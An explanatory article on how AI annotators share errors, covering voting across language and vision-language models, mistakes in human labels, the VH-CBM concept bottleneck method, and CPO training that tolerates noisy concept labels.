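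Other tasks give similar results. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found that 17 vision-language models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters on questions about images. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 numerical estimates from different small models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In the same study, a vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

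In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the questions had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time, so the study's figure would be no evidence for its conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

### Do different developers make different errors?

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Bugaud found an average correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. The difference was smaller in Kohli's panel, where each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference.

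Models from different companies can make the same errors because they can share components and training data. LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V all use CLIP's image encoder. If that encoder fails to capture the stripes on a sparrow's chest, none of the three language models receives that detail, and if they learned from similar captions, they will probably fill it in the same way. Their agreement then reflects what captions usually mention about sparrows, so a vote among them can't recover the stripes.

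More elaborate voting helps only a little. Kohli tried weighting the models by accuracy and estimating each one's typical confusions. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulated panel with independent errors. Bugaud gave each model family one vote, which corrected 26% of the questions on which the majority had outvoted a correct best model. But such questions made up only 2.5% of the total, and the method lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions. His figures imply an overall loss of about 0.1 points. A version that also learned from questions with known answers gained 0.6 to 2.5 points.

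For a rare concept, accepting "present" only if every annotator reports it makes positive labels more reliable when the annotators err independently, but can make them less reliable when they share false positives. In the earlier example of a concept found in 2% of photographs, only 27% of the annotator's positive labels were true. If three such annotators err independently, 99% of their unanimous positive labels are true. If their false positives coincide while their misses are independent, only 23% are true, which is worse than with one annotator, because the rule discards some true cases and keeps every false one.

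*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) addresses this problem by letting the overlap in errors differ between cases where the correct answer is yes and cases where it is no. Its model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, is used to set how many yes votes to require when a wrong yes and a wrong no are not equally harmful. Fitting the model requires cases with known answers.

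### Errors in human labels

Known answers usually come from people, who also make mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models to look for such mistakes in four datasets that label whether a text is consistent with its source. They averaged the probabilities from four models, each given four prompts, on 160 examples per dataset. Where the models' answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing the original label or the models' answer.

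| Dataset | Models disagreed with the original label | Original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM, summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC, fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Across the four datasets, the models were wrong in slightly more than half of their disagreements with the human labels, so replacing every disputed label would have done more harm than good. But when the models gave their answer a probability above 0.95, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were human errors. Removing or reversing the training labels that the models disputed most confidently improved a student model by up to 4%, while doing the same to random labels did not help.

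Nahum and colleagues also report that GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% on the corrected labels. The higher figure probably overstates the model's accuracy. They changed labels only where the models disagreed with them, so each correction moved a label towards the models' answer, and any error that people and models shared remained. The error rates in the table are probably too low because they leave out these shared errors.

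Image datasets also contain wrong labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 12% of ImageNet's validation photographs of animals are mislabeled, with more than 90% mislabeled in some classes.

The quality of human labels depends heavily on who provides them. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, crowd workers with little screening agreed with one another on only 60.5% of examples. Two researchers agreed on 75.7% of the disputed examples at first and on 93.2% after discussing them. Labels from language models were an estimated 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human ones, so it makes sense to reserve careful human work for a small part of the data.

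### Spreading a few expert labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues introduced VH-CBM, a concept bottleneck model built around this division of work. People label the concepts in a few hundred images, and the model extends those labels to the remaining images based on how similar their image vectors are to those of the labeled ones.

An image encoder, either CLIP or DINOv3, first turns every training image into a vector. The method then standardises these vectors, which normally means subtracting each entry's average and dividing by its spread. This can expose small differences. In the earlier toy example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) had a cosine of 0.989, but subtracting their average, (11, 11, 11), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions.

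Each concept then gets a Gaussian process, a method that predicts a value for a new point from labelled points nearby and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Its kernel determines how much one image affects another:

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

Here z and z′ are two image vectors, ρ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance, and α² is the variance before the process has seen any labels. With one labelled image and no noise in its label, the prediction for another image is simple. Let m be the value that the process assumes without evidence, y the label, and κ the kernel divided by α². Then

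prediction = m + κ(y − m)

variance = α²(1 − κ²)

Suppose m is 0.2 and an expert has marked one sparrow's chest as striped, so y = 1. A very similar photograph with κ = 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.92 and has little remaining variance. A photograph with κ = 0.1 gets 0.28 and keeps 99% of the variance. With many labelled images, the process combines their influence and accounts for the overlap between similar images.

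For a concept with several exclusive values, such as colour, VH-CBM uses one process per value and converts their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A linear layer then learns to predict the final answer from the concept scores of the whole training set. VH-CBM doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so a badly matched concept name can't distort the labels, and only the experts need to understand the name.

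### Results with 340 labelled images

Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds. The final 340 images make up 0.71% of the training data in Shapes3D, 1.4% in CelebA, 4.8% in Derma (a set of skin lesions) and 7.0% in CUB. The table shows the F1 score for the concepts, averaged over "present" and "absent".

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
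|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, all human labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Standard CBM, 340 images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

VH-CBM with CLIP beats LaBo on every dataset, although both start from CLIP's image vectors. The difference is 35 points on Shapes3D, where about 1% or less of the data has human labels, and 14 points on CelebA, where 1.4% does. CLIP's image vectors must therefore contain much of the information that is missing from its scores against concept names.

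The previous study's concept AUCs below 0.5 were probably not ROC areas, because the new paper reports far higher ROC areas for Label-free CBM, with 0.72 on Shapes3D, 0.68 on CelebA and 0.45 on CUB. The CUB result is still slightly worse than guessing.

VH-CBM's high accuracy on CUB needs some caution because it is partly evidence that DINOv3 recognises species. The cleaned labels are the same for every bird of a species, and 340 random photographs would include at least one bird from about 82% of the 200 species. The model can therefore get many concepts right by finding a labelled bird of the same species and copying its labels, even if the chest is out of view.

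A linear classifier trained on the same vectors and labels is a strong alternative to VH-CBM. VH-CBM produced better concepts in six of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, but the linear classifier matched or slightly beat it on CelebA and Derma with DINOv3. A project could reasonably try the linear classifier first because it is simpler.

### Is VH-CBM better calibrated?

To measure calibration, Debole and colleagues sorted the predictions by score and kept a running total of each outcome minus its score, divided by the number of predictions. The calibration error is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this total. If a model gives ten photographs a score of 0.7 and four of them show the concept, the total starts at 0 and ends at (4 − 7)/10 = −0.3, so the error is at least 0.3.

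VH-CBM's error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on every dataset. The standard CBM with all human labels had errors of 0.38 on Shapes3D, 0.32 on CelebA, 0.41 on Derma and 0.32 on CUB. The Shapes3D error is strange because the model's concepts are almost perfect on that dataset.

A mistake in the calculation may explain it. The logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, may have been applied to predictions that were already probabilities, which would turn 0 into 0.50 and 1 into 0.73. Given the paper's share of positive labels for each dataset, even perfect predictions would then have errors of about 0.43, 0.39, 0.44 and 0.40. These are 0.03 to 0.08 above the reported values, so the match is rough and the explanation is uncertain.

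The comparison with the linear classifier is more informative: with CLIP's vectors, the classifier's error was 0.28 on CelebA and 0.23 on CUB, much higher than VH-CBM's 0.04 and 0.02. On Shapes3D its error was 0.02, slightly lower than VH-CBM's. Good calibration is useful even where the encoder has lost a detail. If striped and plain chests have nearly the same image vector and the experts label enough of both, the process should predict about 0.5 for all of them, and the developers will see that the concept has failed.

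### Which labels should experts provide?

VH-CBM can also select what the experts label next, which is called active learning. In each round, it draws 95 random images and selects the concept labels with the least certain predictions, up to the number needed to label 60 images completely. On CelebA, that is 2,340 of 3,705 possible labels.

Active selection had mixed final scores, although Debole and colleagues present it as an improvement. With CLIP, it raised the concept F1 by 1 to 3 points compared with labelling 60 random images in full. With DINOv3, it lowered the score by 2 points on Shapes3D and CelebA and by 4 on Derma, and made no difference on CUB. Labelling random images in full is probably the better default, since an expert already looking at a bird can judge its other features quickly.

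The main requirement is expert time. The CUB experiment used 340 × 112 labels, or about 38,000. At five seconds each, that is 53 hours, compared with about 750 hours for the whole training set. Fitting the processes took about two minutes per round on Derma, nine on Shapes3D and 45 on CUB or CelebA, with one A100 graphics processor. VH-CBM also must run the image encoder on every new picture, and it can't be used with a model whose embeddings are private.

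### Training that tolerates wrong concepts

Another approach keeps the doubtful labels but changes how the student learns from them. Penaloza and colleagues developed CPO by adapting preference optimisation, which trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. CPO draws a concept label at random from the student's current prediction and compares it with the recorded label. Training changes nothing if the two match, but otherwise it treats the recorded label as the better one and moves the student towards it.

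Let π be the probability that the student gives the recorded label. In ordinary training, the size of the update to the concept's score is 1 − π. CPO makes the same update, but only when the label drawn from the student differs from the recorded one. This happens with probability 1 − π, so the average size of CPO's update is (1 − π)².

| Student's probability for the recorded label | Ordinary update | Average CPO update |
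|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort CPO's updates less than those of ordinary training. But the proof relies on CPO's updates being smaller, and halving every ordinary update would reduce the distortion too. The table also shows that CPO hardly weakens the effect of a label to which the student assigns a probability near zero. It mostly stops the student from raising its probability for labels it already predicts. If 20% of the labels on a group of identical photographs are wrong, both methods still give the right answer, but ordinary training settles at a probability of 0.80 for it and CPO at 0.67.

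The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. On CUB without added errors, CPO raised species accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues also flipped between 10% and 40% of the concept labels, with more flips where the original annotators had been less sure. With these errors, species accuracy was 73.3% with ordinary training and 79.3% with CPO, and the ROC area for concepts rose from 0.876 to 0.913. CPO adds no parameters and little computation. On CelebA without added errors, however, it lowered the ROC area from 0.873 to 0.857.

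None of these tests used labels from a vision-language model. Even the flips based on annotators' confidence were random among labels with the same confidence. If an annotator consistently marks a yellow eyebrow wherever there is a fence post, the student can learn to predict those labels almost perfectly, and CPO then has nothing to correct. The same limit applies to the other training methods that tolerate random noise, such as sharpness-aware minimisation.

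### Matching the repair to the failure

The right repair depends on why the labels are wrong.

| Cause of the errors | How to detect it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's image vector has the detail, but its score for the concept name misses it | A classifier trained on the vectors does much better than the score | Linear classifier or VH-CBM with a few hundred expert-labelled images |
| The image vector lacks the detail | Such a classifier also fails | A model that uses the patch tokens |
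| The image doesn't show the concept | People can't answer either | A "can't tell" option, and no label in the training data |
| The annotator uses an accompanying cue | Accuracy falls when the cue and the class don't match | Expert labels for images that break the pairing |
| Random mistakes | Repeated answers vary | Repeated answers, more data or CPO |

Abstention, or leaving uncertain cases to people, is most useful when the annotator's uncertainty tracks its errors. Kohli mentions a 2025 method by Jung and colleagues, *Trust or Escalate*, that uses one model's confidence to decide which cases to pass to people and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with them. Disagreement between models can also be used to select cases, but in Kohli's main test it would have selected most of the data. People would have had to check the 681 of 1,000 items on which the nine models disagreed, and 29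 of the panel's 280 errors would still have been missed.

Neither method will catch a shortcut that every model shares. Catching one requires images in which the usual cue appears without the class, or the class without the cue. In a VLM-CBM project, people have already labelled the species, so only the cue has to be found, and CLIP can often recognise an obvious cue such as a fence post or a lake. Researchers can then sort the photographs into four groups, according to whether the species normally has a yellow eyebrow and whether a post is in view, and have experts label 50 from each. If the annotator is 80% accurate in a group, a sample of 50 will estimate that accuracy to within about 11 percentage points. A random sample of 200 photographs might include only a few from the rarest group.

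If the collection has no such photographs, the project has to take new ones or edit existing ones. Similarly, Debole and colleagues say that concept leakage generally can't be removed without images from outside the usual data.

Once a group with many errors has been found, experts should check more labels from that group first, but they should also check a random sample of the labels that every model agreed on with high confidence. If 100 of these contain no errors, the error rate among all such labels is probably below 3%. At the error rate in Kohli's panel, a sample of 100 would contain about nine errors.
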